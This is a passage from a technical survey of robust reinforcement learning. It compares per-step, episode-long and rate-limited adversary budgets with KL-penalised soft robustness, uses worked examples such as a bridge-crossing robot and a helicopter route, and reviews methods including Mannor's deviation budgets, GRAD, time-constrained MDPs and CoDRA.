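| At most 0.1 per step | 10 | 100 pushes of 0.1 in the same direction |
| At most 0.1 per step, at no more than 10 steps | 1 | 10 pushes of 0.1 in the same direction |
| Total squared disturbance at most 0.1 | 3.2 | 100 pushes of 0.032 in the same direction |
| At most 0.1 per step, changing by at most 0.02 | 9.8 | Builds up to 0.1 over five steps, then holds it |

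As in the wind example, random pushes mostly cancel out. If each has size 0.1, the drift has a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of drifting by 10 is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. A limit on the push at each step still allows that drift, so the protagonist has to prepare for it, and also for a force that reverses at every step. Those reversing pushes cancel out here, but they could shake a robot whose joints oscillate at the same rate.

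Capping the total squared disturbance only partly solves the problem. Random pushes of size 0.1 have a total of 1, so a cap of 0.1 excludes them as well as the steady push. If the designer raises the cap to 1 to allow the random pushes, the adversary can again apply the steady push of 0.1 and cause the drift of 10. The cap does make the adversary choose between many small pushes and a few large ones, and a cap of 0.1 would also allow a single push of 0.32.

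The limit on change, by contrast, prevents rapid reversals but hardly reduces the steady drift. It therefore suits wind, which can blow from one side for a long time, better than collisions, which are sudden and rare. A cap on the number of disturbed steps describes collisions better.

### Keeping track of the unspent budget

When the disturbance is limited at each step, the worst that can still happen depends only on the robot's current state. A budget for the whole episode makes it also depend on how much of that budget the adversary has left, so the state has to include the remaining budget.

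Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, worked out how to do this for a cap on the number of deviations. They objected that ordinary robust MDPs assume everything goes wrong at once. In one of their examples, a helicopter pilot must choose a route when there may be a storm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on each leg of a trip the mountain route earns 5, or 0 in a storm, while the coastal route earns 3 in any weather. The table gives the best next route and the total the pilot can guarantee.

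| Legs left | No more storms possible | One more storm possible | A storm possible on every leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mountain, 5 | Coast, 3 | Coast, 3 |
| 2 | Mountain, 10 | Coast, 6 | Coast, 6 |
| 3 | Mountain, 15 | Mountain, 10 | Coast, 9 |
| 10 | Mountain, 50 | Mountain, 45 | Coast, 30 |

With two legs left, the right choice depends on whether the storm has already happened. Over ten legs, a pilot who prepares for a storm on every leg guarantees only 30, when a guarantee of 45 was possible.

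The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode. If the adversary has d deviations left, then the value of state s at time t is

V_t(s, d) = max over a of min{ E₀[r + V_{t+1}(s′, d)], min over p of E_p[r + V_{t+1}(s′, d − 1)] },

where E₀ is the average under the nominal model and E_p is the average under a deviation p. The adversary either saves its budget or spends one unit, whichever hurts more. When d = 0, only the nominal term remains. The calculation has to cover D + 1 versions of every state, which is affordable for a small D.

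Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing D. If each step deviates independently with a known probability, the formula gives a number of deviations that an episode is unlikely to exceed. For 100 steps, each with a 5% chance of deviating, at most 11 steps deviate with 95% probability. But the formula fails if deviations cluster, as storms often do.

They tested the method in 2012 on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About 10 customers come on an ordinary day and 20 on a rush day. When D was close to the expected number of rushes, the method's policy earned about as much as one computed from the true chance of a rush. Policies computed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

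Grand-Clément points out that, unlike in ordinary robust MDPs, the decision maker in this model has to know how many deviations have already happened. The shop can count them, because 20 or more customers come on an ordinary day only about 0.35% of the time, but a robot on a slightly slippery floor may be unable to.

### Choosing when to strike

An adversary with a shared budget can do more harm than one with separate limits at each step and the same total, because it can save the budget for the steps where a disturbance does the most damage. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) compared two attacks on a robot's motor commands. One had a fixed limit at each step and chose each disturbance without considering later ones. The other simulated several steps ahead, divided a shared budget among them, applied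 the first disturbance, and then planned again with what was left. The second attack did much more harm with the same total budget. But it also planned ahead, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from sharing the budget and how much from planning.

*ACReL* (2021) describes how a learned adversary used its budget when an agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. In some episodes, the adversary used its whole budget at the start, and if that failed, the agent was safe for the rest of the episode. In others, it saved some of its budget until the agent had to pass close to the lava, then used all that remained in one final move.

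An episode-long budget can also make robustness easier to prove. Earlier proofs relied on false readings never changing the policy's action at any step, so a single changed action could make the proof useless. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, capped the total squared error in the readings and proved a lower limit on the total reward. The policy adds random noise to its observations, which limits how much the adversary's errors can change the outcome. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward undefended policies earned under attack. The guarantee covers false readings but not pushes or changes to the physics.

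### Disturbances that cannot change quickly

In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) limited the size of the disturbance to ε and also limited its change from one step to the next, usually to ε/5. With the ε/5 limit, going from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other takes ten steps.

The GRAD training method builds a collection of protagonist and adversary policies. In each round, it calculates how often each side should use each of its existing policies, given that the other side also chooses its mixture optimally. It then trains a new protagonist against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of protagonists, and adds both to the collection.

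The 2023 experiments covered five simulated robots. Liang and colleagues tested each finished policy against fresh adversaries and reported the median of ten training runs. When the adversary distorted sensor readings and could change only slowly, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the best competing method's. When the adversary altered motor commands on Humanoid, GRAD led by 40% against slowly changing adversaries and by 17% against adversaries limited only at each step. One of the competing methods for sensor errors had also trained against slowly changing adversaries, so the limit alone can't explain GRAD's lead there, and the varied collection of opponents probably helped too.

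Liang and colleagues also varied the limit on change while attacking a policy trained with an earlier defence. The attack did the most harm at a limit of 0.02 and less at looser limits. Loosening a limit can't make the true worst case less harmful, so the adversary must have missed stronger attacks when it had more freedom. In this case, the limit made the adversary stronger by narrowing its search, and tests without the limit had made the policy look more robust than it was.

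### Slowly changing physics

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to physical properties such as mass. The adversary controlled three properties of each robot, scaled from 0 to 1, and could change them by at most 0.001 per step. Moving one property across its whole range would take 1,000 steps, the usual maximum length of an episode in these tasks.

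They added this limit to RARL and to M2TD3, a 2022 method that also trains against the worst physical properties. The table gives average scores over five robots and ten seeds, on a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. For the first column, they trained new adversaries with the same limit on change. For the others, they tried 1,000 fixed combinations of the properties.

| Training | Worst case, slow changes | Worst case, fixed properties | Average, fixed properties |
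|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with limited change | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with limited change | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

The limit greatly improved M2TD3's performance against slow changes and on average, but hardly changed its worst-case score with fixed properties. It therefore seems to have made the policy less conservative with little loss of robustness. On Ant, however, the worst-case score with fixed properties fell from 1 to −0.06, so the benefit of robust training disappeared.

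RARL improved on all three measures, but against slow changes it only matched domain randomisation, which needs no adversary. The scale also exaggerates gains where M2TD3 has only a small advantage over ordinary training, because it divides by that advantage. M2TD3 with limited change scored 5.16 on Hopper but only 1.38 on Walker.

The limit on change also makes the current physical properties part of the state, because they determine what the adversary can do next. A real robot usually can't observe its exact friction or mass, and without this information there may, in theory, be no fixed best policy to learn. But showing M2TD3's protagonist the true values raised its score against slow changes only from 2.90 to 3.07.

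Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, extended the approach to tasks with a safety constraint. In their version, the limit on change grows during the episode:

L(t) = L(t−1) + c‖w(t−1)‖, with c between 0 and 1.

If each disturbance can be at most 0.1, two consecutive ones can never differ by more than 0.2. Starting from L = 0.02 with c = 0.5, four disturbances of size 0.1 raise the limit on this difference to 0.22, after which it has no effect. Across four tasks, the defence reduced safety costs under attack by a factor of up to 191 and increased reward by a factor of up to 1.34. The factor of 191 is hard to interpret because a ratio of costs can become huge when the lower cost is close to zero.

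### The same limit in every situation

A push that does nothing to a robot standing on the near bank can throw it off the bridge. If the designer sets the limit low enough for the robot to cross the bridge, the adversary will be too weak everywhere else. Capping the number of pushes doesn't solve this, because one push at the right moment can still throw the robot off.

Some evidence of this problem comes from legged robots. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a walking controller for the four-legged robot Aliengo by distorting its observations. The attack concentrated on vulnerable moments, such as certain leg positions, and did more harm than two other attacks with the same ε, especially at larger budgets. The definition in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) already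 allows a different set of disturbances for each state, but someone still has to choose those sets.

### Why adversaries push as hard as they can

Lee and Lee argue that an adversary with no penalty on its disturbances has an incentive to keep enlarging them. It may therefore reach the limit ε more often than designers expect. For a small disturbance w, the change in return is roughly g·w, where the vector g gives the effect of each component of w. The most harmful disturbance is then w = −εg/‖g‖, whose size is always exactly ε.

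Where larger disturbances do more harm, the adversary will usually push as hard as the limit ε allows, so the protagonist practises mostly against disturbances of that size. If ε is twice as large as it should be, the typical push in training is also twice as large, and the protagonist gets little practice against the small disturbances it will usually meet. The largest disturbance is not always the most harmful, however. The most harmful mass for a robot, for example, may lie in the middle of the allowed range.

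### Harder calculations

Linking the steps or states usually makes the exact worst case harder to calculate. If the adversary in Mannor and colleagues' model must choose in advance which D states to change, and the decision maker never observes the changes, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The problem is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

Finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard for uncertainty sets in general. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the hardness proof doesn't apply when all the transition probabilities share a single budget. The problem may still be hard with a shared budget, but the paper's algorithm did much better than brute force.

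They also argue that separate limits are too conservative because the limits form a cube, and most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies near its corners, where everything deviates at once. In ten dimensions, a sphere that just fits inside a cube fills 0.25% of it. But volume is a poor measure of conservatism, since the worst case depends on the most harmful point in the set, even if little of the set's volume lies near that point.

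Adding the unspent budget to the state can also go wrong. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) lets the adversary multiply each transition's probability by some factor, as long as the product of the factors along any episode is at most η. With η = 20, the adversary could double the chance of a bad outcome four times in an episode (2⁴ = 16), but not five. The paper proves that the worst expected return under this budget equals the average return over the worst 5% of undisturbed episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

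They then proposed to find the best policy by adding the remaining budget to the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that this can give a suboptimal policy, however finely the budget is divided. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traced the failure to a gap between a policy's calculated value and its actual CVaR. In effect, the policy acts on an assumed remaining budget, and an adversary that has spent its budget differently can exploit this. Mannor and colleagues avoid the problem because their decision maker observes each deviation after it happens.

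## What changes when the adversary pays for deviating from the nominal model?

Under a hard limit, the adversary can use any disturbance within the limit without penalty, but none beyond it. A *divergence penalty* instead lets the adversary choose any model and penalizes it more the further that model is from the nominal one. The adversary therefore deviates only where the harm it causes outweighs the penalty.

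Researchers call this *soft robustness*. They also use the term for averaging over several models, which has no penalty for deviating and no real adversary.

### Soft robustness as an average

In *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018) score a policy by its average return over the models in the uncertainty set instead of its worst return. The designer supplies a distribution ω over these models, and the protagonist maximises the average of R(π, P) with P drawn from ω.

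Their example is a choice between founding a startup, teaching in a school and an intermediate plan. All three succeed with the same probability p, which is 0.8 in the nominal model. The uncertainty set has five values of p between 0.1 and 0.8, which average 0.368 under one of their weightings. The last three columns give expected rewards calculated from their payoffs.

| Plan | Success | Failure | Nominal, p = 0.8 | Average, p = 0.368 | Worst, p = 0.1 |
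|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 100,000 | −100,000 | 60,000 | −26,400 | −80,000 |
| Intermediate | 5,000 | −100 | 3,980 | 1,777 | 410 |
| Teaching | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 | 736 | 200 |

An agent that optimizes for the nominal model founds the startup, while one that optimizes the average over possible models takes the intermediate plan. The intermediate plan also has the best worst case, so an agent that solved the robust problem exactly would choose it too. Derman and colleagues report that their robust agent earned less than their soft-robust one. With these payoffs, the difference probably comes from how the agents learned rather than from their objectives.

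The theory assumes that nature draws a new model every time the agent visits a state. Derman and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning in the average model. The assumption is a poor fit for a robot whose unknown mass stays the same for the whole episode.

The difference can change the best policy. In the bridge example, suppose the chance of being thrown off at each step is either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability. If nature redraws it at every step, the chance averages 0.1 and crossing has an expected return of −0.30, so the robot should stay on the bank. If nature draws it once per episode, as domain randomisation does, the robot gets across 55% of the time and the expected return is 0.11, so it should cross.

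In the 2018 experiments on balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, the soft-robust policies fell between the ordinary and the worst-case ones. A different weighting made the pole-balancing policy behave much like the worst-case one, so the result depends on the choice of weights. The reported pendulum results are the best average over 200 of 800 test episodes, which makes erratic policies look better than they are.

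### Soft robustness as a price

The second kind of soft robustness needs only one model, P₀, and a price τ. Let V be the return that follows each possible outcome. The adversary solves

min over P of { E_P[V] + τ KL(P‖P₀) },

where KL(P‖P₀) is the sum over outcomes of P log(P/P₀). A higher τ makes deviations more expensive and the adversary weaker.

This minimum has a closed form. Let Z = E_P₀[exp(−V/τ)], and define a new distribution P* = P₀ exp(−V/τ)/Z, which makes low-return outcomes more likely and high-return ones less likely. Substituting P* into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any P,

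E_P[V] + τ KL(P‖P₀) = τ KL(P‖P*) − τ log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on P, and the KL divergence from P* is never negative and is zero when P = P*. So the adversary's best choice is P*, and the minimum is

−τ log E_P₀[exp(−V/τ)].

Suppose that V is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so the nominal average is 9.

| τ | Penalised value | Probability of the bad outcome under P* | Average return under P* | KL divergence |
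|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.74 | 0.15 | 8.45 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 7.53 | 0.45 | 5.49 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 1.96 |

The penalised value is the average return in the worst-case model plus the adversary's penalty. At τ = 5, the average return is 5.49 and the penalty is 5 × 0.41, or about 2.04, so the penalised value is about 7.53. This value approaches the nominal 9 as τ grows, and it approaches 0, the worst outcome that the nominal model allows, as τ falls towards 0.

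The adversary can never produce an outcome that has zero probability under P₀, because the KL divergence would be infinite. In a deterministic robot simulator, each state and action leads to exactly one next state, so a KL-penalised adversary can't change anything, however small the penalty's weight. The nominal model therefore needs some noise. If the nominal force has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, shifting its mean by w gives a KL divergence of w²/(2σ²). Penalising the square of a push, as Lee and Lee do, is then a KL penalty on shifting the mean.

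*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) instead penalises total variation, the amount of probability that the adversary moves. In the example, moving one unit of probability from the good outcome to the bad one adds τ to the penalty and lowers the return by 10. The adversary therefore moves all of the good outcome's probability if τ is below 10 and none of it if τ is above 10. The adversary can also move probability to outcomes that the nominal model rules out.

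In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, Tang, Liu and Xu (2024) warn that in large problems, an adversary free to choose any transition may choose unrealistic ones, which makes the policy too conservative. They therefore describe the dynamics by a small number of underlying factors and let the adversary change only those.

### From one step to a whole episode

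In a task with many steps, V is the value of the next state. Putting the closed form into the Bellman equation gives

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − γτ log E_P₀[exp(−V(s′)/τ)] }.

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) derives this equation, with β in place of 1/τ. The equation contains no minimisation over models, only an average under the nominal model, which is why some learning algorithms for this problem need no separate adversary.

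Without discounting, the logarithms and exponentials cancel from one step to the next, so a policy's score is −τ log E_P₀[exp(−R/τ)], where R is the total return of an episode. The score therefore depends only on the distribution of returns under the nominal model. If rewards are discounted, the formula still holds for each step but not for the whole return.

In the bridge example, suppose the robot slips off with probability 0.01 at each of the 10 steps in the nominal model, and the adversary can make slipping more likely but is penalized for doing so. At τ = 1, crossing has a value of 0.52. Staying on the bank, which has a value of 0, becomes the better choice only when τ falls below 0.445. If the crossing has 100 steps with a slip probability of 0.001 each, that threshold is 0.444.

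So a fixed penalty for deviating has nearly the same effect on both bridges. By contrast, when the adversary could take control with a fixed probability α, lengthening the bridge from 10 steps to 100 cut the threshold by a factor of ten. A KL limit at each step would have a similar problem, because a longer bridge would allow the adversary more total deviation.

A penalty also avoids tracking how much of a divergence budget remains. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) points out a further problem with limiting the total KL divergence. The total weights each deviation by the chance of reaching it, so the limit barely restricts what happens after a very unlikely event. If the adversary could reconsider its plan after such an event, it would want to deviate far more there. With a fixed penalty rate, the adversary has no total allowance to reallocate.

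### The link to risk

The formula −τ log E_P₀[exp(−V/τ)] appeared in control theory well before robust reinforcement learning. Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981 studied *risk-sensitive control*, in which the controller trusts its model but dislikes variable outcomes. For large τ, the formula is approximately

E[V] − Var(V)/(2τ),

and this is exact if V has a Gaussian distribution. In the example, the variance is 9, so the approximation gives 8.78 at τ = 20, close to the true 8.74. At τ = 5 it gives 8.10 instead of 7.53, because it ignores how lopsided the gamble is.

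The same policy is therefore optimal both for someone who is risk-averse and sure of the model and for someone who is risk-neutral and doubts it. We can't tell from the policy's behaviour which explanation is right.

Zhang, Hu and Li prove a more general version for convex risk measures. A *convex risk measure* is a function that turns uncertain returns into a single number for risk and satisfies three conditions: higher returns never increase the risk, adding a sure amount m lowers the risk by exactly m, and mixing two sets of returns never gives more risk than the same mixture of their separate risks. They show that every such measure has a penalty for which the risk-sensitive problem and the penalised robust problem give every policy the same value. The KL penalty corresponds to the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[exp(−βV)].

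An ordinary robust MDP is also a special case, in which the penalty is zero for models inside the uncertainty set and infinite for models outside it. Zhang, Hu and Li recommend a soft penalty when nobody can specify the uncertainty set in advance, although somebody still has to choose how heavily to penalize deviations.

### Why a price is not just a limit in disguise

At τ = 5, the adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome to 0.45, which is a KL divergence of 0.41 from the nominal model. If the designer replaces the penalty with a hard KL limit of 0.41, the adversary chooses the same distribution, but the value falls from 7.53 to 5.49 because the score no longer includes the penalty.

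This can change what the protagonist does. Suppose the protagonist could also take a safe action that always returns 6. With a penalty of τ = 5, it prefers the gamble, which is worth 7.53. With a limit of 0.41, the gamble is worth 5.49, so the protagonist takes the safe action. It also does so under the penalty when τ is below about 2.9.

Hansen and colleagues work out when the two problems have the same solution. For every limit on the adversary's deviation, some penalty on deviation gives the same policy. The reverse is guaranteed only if it doesn't matter whether the protagonist or the adversary commits first. The order does matter here, since the value is 7.53 if the protagonist commits first and 7.56 if the adversary does. When the adversary commits first, its best choice is to raise the probability of the bad outcome to 0.4, where the two actions have equal value.

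The penalty coefficient that matches a given limit also depends on the policy. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on these methods in economics, shows that when either the limit or the coefficient is fixed, the implied value of the other changes from plan to plan. In a robot task, the matching coefficient can also differ between states. Tang and colleagues cite a proof that penalised and constrained robust MDPs have equal values if the designer chooses the penalty properly, but a single constant τ will not usually achieve this in every state.

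### Rescaling the rewards

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant makes no difference to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, apart from numerical effects. It also doesn't change the adversary's choice under a KL limit. It does change that choice under a fixed penalty coefficient, because the harm grows while the penalty for causing it stays the same. Here is the gamble again at τ = 5 and at a KL limit of 0.41.

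| Rewards multiplied by | Nominal average | Bad-outcome probability, price | Penalised value | Bad-outcome probability, limit | Value with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.45 | 7.53 | 0.45 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 90 | nearly 1 | 11.5 | 0.45 | 54.9 |

In the last row, a safe action would return 60, so the protagonist, which preferred the gamble at the original scale, now avoids it. Rescaling the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing τ by c. A value of τ is therefore hard to interpret without the reward scale, and normalising rewards to stabilise training also changes the adversary's strength. Adding a constant to every return does not affect the adversary.

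Within a single task, the same sensitivity is useful. A hard-limited adversary uses its whole KL allowance wherever outcomes differ at all, whereas a penalised one deviates much only where the difference is large. If the good outcome were worth only 0.1 more than the bad one, the penalised adversary would raise the bad outcome's probability from 0.100 to 0.102 at τ = 5. The disturbance therefore adapts to each state, which the same hard limit everywhere did not allow, and the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which states are dangerous.

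The adversary's strength may also drift during training. A protagonist that can barely walk has little return to lose. Once it walks well, a fall loses much more return, so larger deviations become worth the penalty to the adversary at the same τ.

### When the price is too low

If the possible harm has no upper limit, a price that is too low fails to restrain the adversary at all. Let x be a robot's distance from its target, w the adversary's push, and (x + w)² the cost to the robot. The adversary pays γ²w² for the push. Here γ² is control theory's usual symbol for the price, and γ has nothing to do with the discount factor. The adversary maximises

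(x + w)² − γ²w².

If γ² is greater than 1, the best push is w = x/(γ² − 1), and the maximum is x²γ²/(γ² − 1). For x = 1, this gives:

| Price, γ² | Best push | Penalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 101 |
| 1 or less | no largest push | no finite value |

At γ² = 1, the expression becomes x² + 2xw, which grows without limit whenever x is not zero. Below 1, increasing a large push adds more harm than penalty, so the value is not finite even at x = 0. Control theorists call this *breakdown*, and it causes the sharp threshold in linear-quadratic control.

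A penalty weight γ² that is large enough for one step may be too small for many. If the robot drifts freely for N steps and only its final position counts, the adversary can spread its push evenly over all of them. A total push of W then incurs a penalty of γ²W²/N, so the value is finite only if γ² exceeds N. A smaller weight can suffice if the protagonist corrects the drift, and H∞ control looks for the lowest γ at which some controller keeps the value finite.

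If the push can be at most ε, the loss is at most (|x| + ε)², so a hard limit on the push can't cause breakdown here. When x is not zero, such a limit matches a penalty coefficient of 1 + |x|/ε. This is always above 1, so coefficients at or below 1 match no hard limit.

In the gamble with returns of 10 and 0, the adversary can't drive the expected return to negative infinity, because the worst possible return is 0. The same is true for a simulated robot with bounded rewards and a fixed episode length. Setting the penalty too low then leads to extreme disturbances and an over-conservative policy, and the mistake is harder to notice because the program still returns finite numbers.

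### The same choice in decision theory

Economists use this penalty to model people who don't fully trust their own forecasts. Under what Hansen and Sargent call *multiplier preferences*, a person ranks each plan by the minimum over P of E_P[u] + θ KL(P‖P₀), where u is the person's utility and θ plays the role of τ. The name comes from the Lagrange multiplier, the weight that enforces a limit in a constrained problem. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on KL gives *constraint preferences*.

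Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, place these rules in a larger family called *variational preferences*. A person in this family prefers plan f to plan g exactly when

min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) } > min over p of { E_p[u(g)] + c(p) }.

The function c(p) measures how reluctant the person is to take the probabilities p seriously. Different choices of c give different familiar rules:

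- If c is zero at one distribution and infinite everywhere else, the person maximises ordinary expected utility.
- If c is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the person maximises the worst case over that set. This is the *multiple priors* rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, and constraint preferences are one example.
- If c is θ times the KL divergence from P₀, the person has multiplier preferences.

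Maccheroni and colleagues derive this family from conditions on a person's choices, which gives the multiplier rule a justification beyond mathematical convenience. They extend the family to decisions over time in *Dynamic variational preferences*.

A working paper by Strzalecki gives conditions for multiplier preferences and shows how to infer the parameter from observed choices. For example, if a designer considers the gamble exactly as good as a sure return of 6, and is cautious only because they distrust the model, their τ is about 2.9. Few designers could make such comparisons reliably for a walking robot, and economists often set the parameter from statistical tests instead.

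### Does a penalty guarantee anything?

One objection to the penalty is that it does not specify the set of models the policy is protected against. After solving the problem with a KL limit of 0.41, a designer can promise an average return of at least 5.49 in every model within that distance. With a penalty coefficient of 5 instead, the designer learns the KL divergence of 0.41 only after solving the problem, and a different policy would have given a different value.

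The reply is that a penalty gives a guarantee for every model, which weakens with distance. Let J be the penalised value. Since J is the minimum over all models, any model P must satisfy

E_P[V] ≥ J − τ KL(P‖P₀).

QuantEcon presents this bound as an attraction of the method. The table compares it with the true worst case for the gamble.

| KL divergence from the nominal model | True worst average return | Bound, τ = 20 | Bound, τ = 5 | Bound, τ = 2 |
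|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.43 | 6.74 | 7.03 | 4.29 |
| 0.41 | 5.49 | 0.59 | 5.49 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 3.11 | below 0 | 2.53 | 2.49 |
| 1.5 | 1.63 | below 0 | 0.03 | 1.49 |

Each penalty coefficient gives an exact bound at one distance from the nominal model and a looser one elsewhere, and the distance where the bound is exact grows as the coefficient falls. For a finished policy, a designer can calculate J at many coefficients and use the tightest bound at each distance. For a single gamble like this one, this gives the true worst case at every KL limit, so the designer can still state an uncertainty set.

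*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) presents a related method for supervised learning. It also replaces a set of distributions with a fixed penalty and still certifies the worst-case loss, though only for small and moderate amounts of robustness.

The reply works only if J is accurate. A learned adversary may miss the worst deviation, which makes both J and the promised return too high. Without discounting, a designer can avoid this by estimating J from ordinary episodes, but rare disasters make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the return is 10 except for one episode in 1,000, when it is 0. At τ = 1, J is 6.86, and the rare failure accounts for 96% of the average inside the logarithm. A test of 100 episodes would include no failures about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be 10.

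The bound also measures distance only by KL divergence, so it gives no guarantee about outcomes to which the nominal model assigns zero probability. If a safety rule specifies the masses, friction levels or forces that a robot has to withstand, a hard set expresses it more directly. A penalty is more suitable when the designer trusts the nominal model near its centre and can't say where plausible errors end.

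## How are penalised adversaries trained, and how well do they work?

Researchers apply these penalties in two main ways. They either train an adversary and penalise it for each disturbance, or calculate the adversary's effect with the soft-minimum formula, so that only the protagonist needs training.

### Dividing the cost by the disturbance

Training a penalised adversary requires choosing a penalty weight. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee try to avoid this choice with a method they first called MMDDPG and later CoDRA. The adversary maximises the ratio of total discounted cost to total discounted squared disturbance, and the protagonist minimises it. The adversary is therefore rewarded for damage per unit of disturbance rather than for total damage.

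Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio, ln C − ln D, because it is easier to differentiate. The protagonist then follows the gradient ∇C/C downhill, and the adversary follows ∇C/C − ∇D/D uphill. The protagonist's gradient doesn't contain D, so the protagonist minimises its cost against a given adversary, and the ratio changes only what the adversary does.

Two neural networks estimate C and D. The algorithm divides each gradient by an average from a batch of stored experience, and it treats this average as a constant, which programmers call a *stop-gradient*. Call the two averages C̄ and D̄. Multiplying the adversary's gradient by C̄ gives

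∇C − (C̄/D̄)∇D,

which is the gradient for an ordinary quadratic penalty with weight C̄/D̄. So CoDRA is in effect a quadratic penalty with a weight that changes at every update. If the designer multiplies every cost by 10, the weight also rises tenfold and the adversary behaves as before, which is not true of a fixed weight.

### Why the exact ratio rewards tiny disturbances

If the undisturbed cost is not zero, C/D grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks. Suppose a robot is at distance 1 from its target and a push w changes its cost to (1 + w)². The ratio, (1 + w)²/w², is 4 for a push of 1, 121 for a push of 0.1 and 10,201 for a push of 0.01. An adversary that maximised the exact ratio would do almost nothing. H∞ control, which inspired the method, avoids this problem by assuming that the system starts at rest at its target, so the cost is zero when there is no disturbance.

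Adding a constant ε to the denominator keeps the ratio finite. In this example, the adversary's best push then equals ε, so the choice of ε also sets the adversary's strength.

Adding a constant to the cost has the opposite effect. Lee and Lee recommend doing this where costs can be negative, because the logarithm needs a positive number. The constant generally changes the solution of the game, although they say it doesn't. For example, with an offset of 1 in the denominator, adding 1 to the cost reduces the adversary's best push from 1 to 0.62.

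The algorithm's approximations also stop the adversary from fading away completely. D̄ is computed from stored disturbances, which include the random noise that both players add to explore. Even if the adversary's own output falls to zero, D̄ stays above zero and the penalty weight stays finite. But the adversary may still be very weak. If the noise has a mean square of 0.04 and the cost is about 1 (invented numbers), the weight is 25 and the best push in the example is about 0.04. The noise, with a typical size of 0.2, would then be about five times as large as the adversary's push.

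### Two pendulums, two outcomes

Lee and Lee compared CoDRA with six other ways of training the same learning algorithm, DDPG. The tasks were to balance either one pole or two poles joined end to end on a cart. For each test, the table gives the average cost and standard deviation over training runs for CoDRA and for the alternative with the lowest average. The reported t-statistics imply about 20 runs per method.

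| Task | Test | CoDRA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two poles | No push | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.90 (random forces) |
| Two poles | Push of 2 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 2.54 ± 1.45 (random forces) |
| Two poles | Push of 4 | 2.63 ± 0.74 | 5.13 ± 1.47 (RARL) |
| Two poles | Push of 6 | 7.29 ± 1.20 | 8.01 ± 0.91 (RARL) |
| Two poles | Average over changed masses | 0.89 ± 0.71 | 1.28 ± 1.16 (random forces) |
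| Two poles | First pole halved, second doubled | 6.17 ± 4.07 | 1.65 ± 1.74 (PR-MDP) |
| One pole | No push | 1.91 ± 3.92 | 0.59 ± 0.44 (RARL) |
| One pole | Push of 6 | 34.14 ± 22.84 | 28.48 ± 19.02 (RARL) |
| One pole | Average over changed masses | 6.77 ± 7.49 | 3.17 ± 3.33 (domain randomisation) |
| One pole | Pole quartered, cart doubled | 16.67 ± 20.49 | 10.44 ± 15.94 (no adversary) |

With two poles, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every push strength. It clearly beat training with random forces at pushes of 0 and 2, so exploration noise is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. But for one combination of masses, CoDRA's cost was nearly four times the PR-MDP's.

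With one pole, CoDRA had a higher average cost than the best alternative in all four tests. The runs varied too much for any of these differences to be clear, but there is no sign of a benefit. One possible reason is that the undisturbed cost was close to zero with two poles but not with one, so the ratio worked better in the two-pole task. Two tasks are too few to tell, and the higher undisturbed cost with one pole may be a result of poor training.

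An earlier version of Lee and Lee's paper tested the method on two robot-arm tasks with ten seeds. Under random forces, the method did about as well as RARL at reaching for a target and better at pushing an object to a target. Those tests didn't use a new adversary, so they don't show how well the policies would handle deliberately chosen forces.

### Adjusting the weight during training

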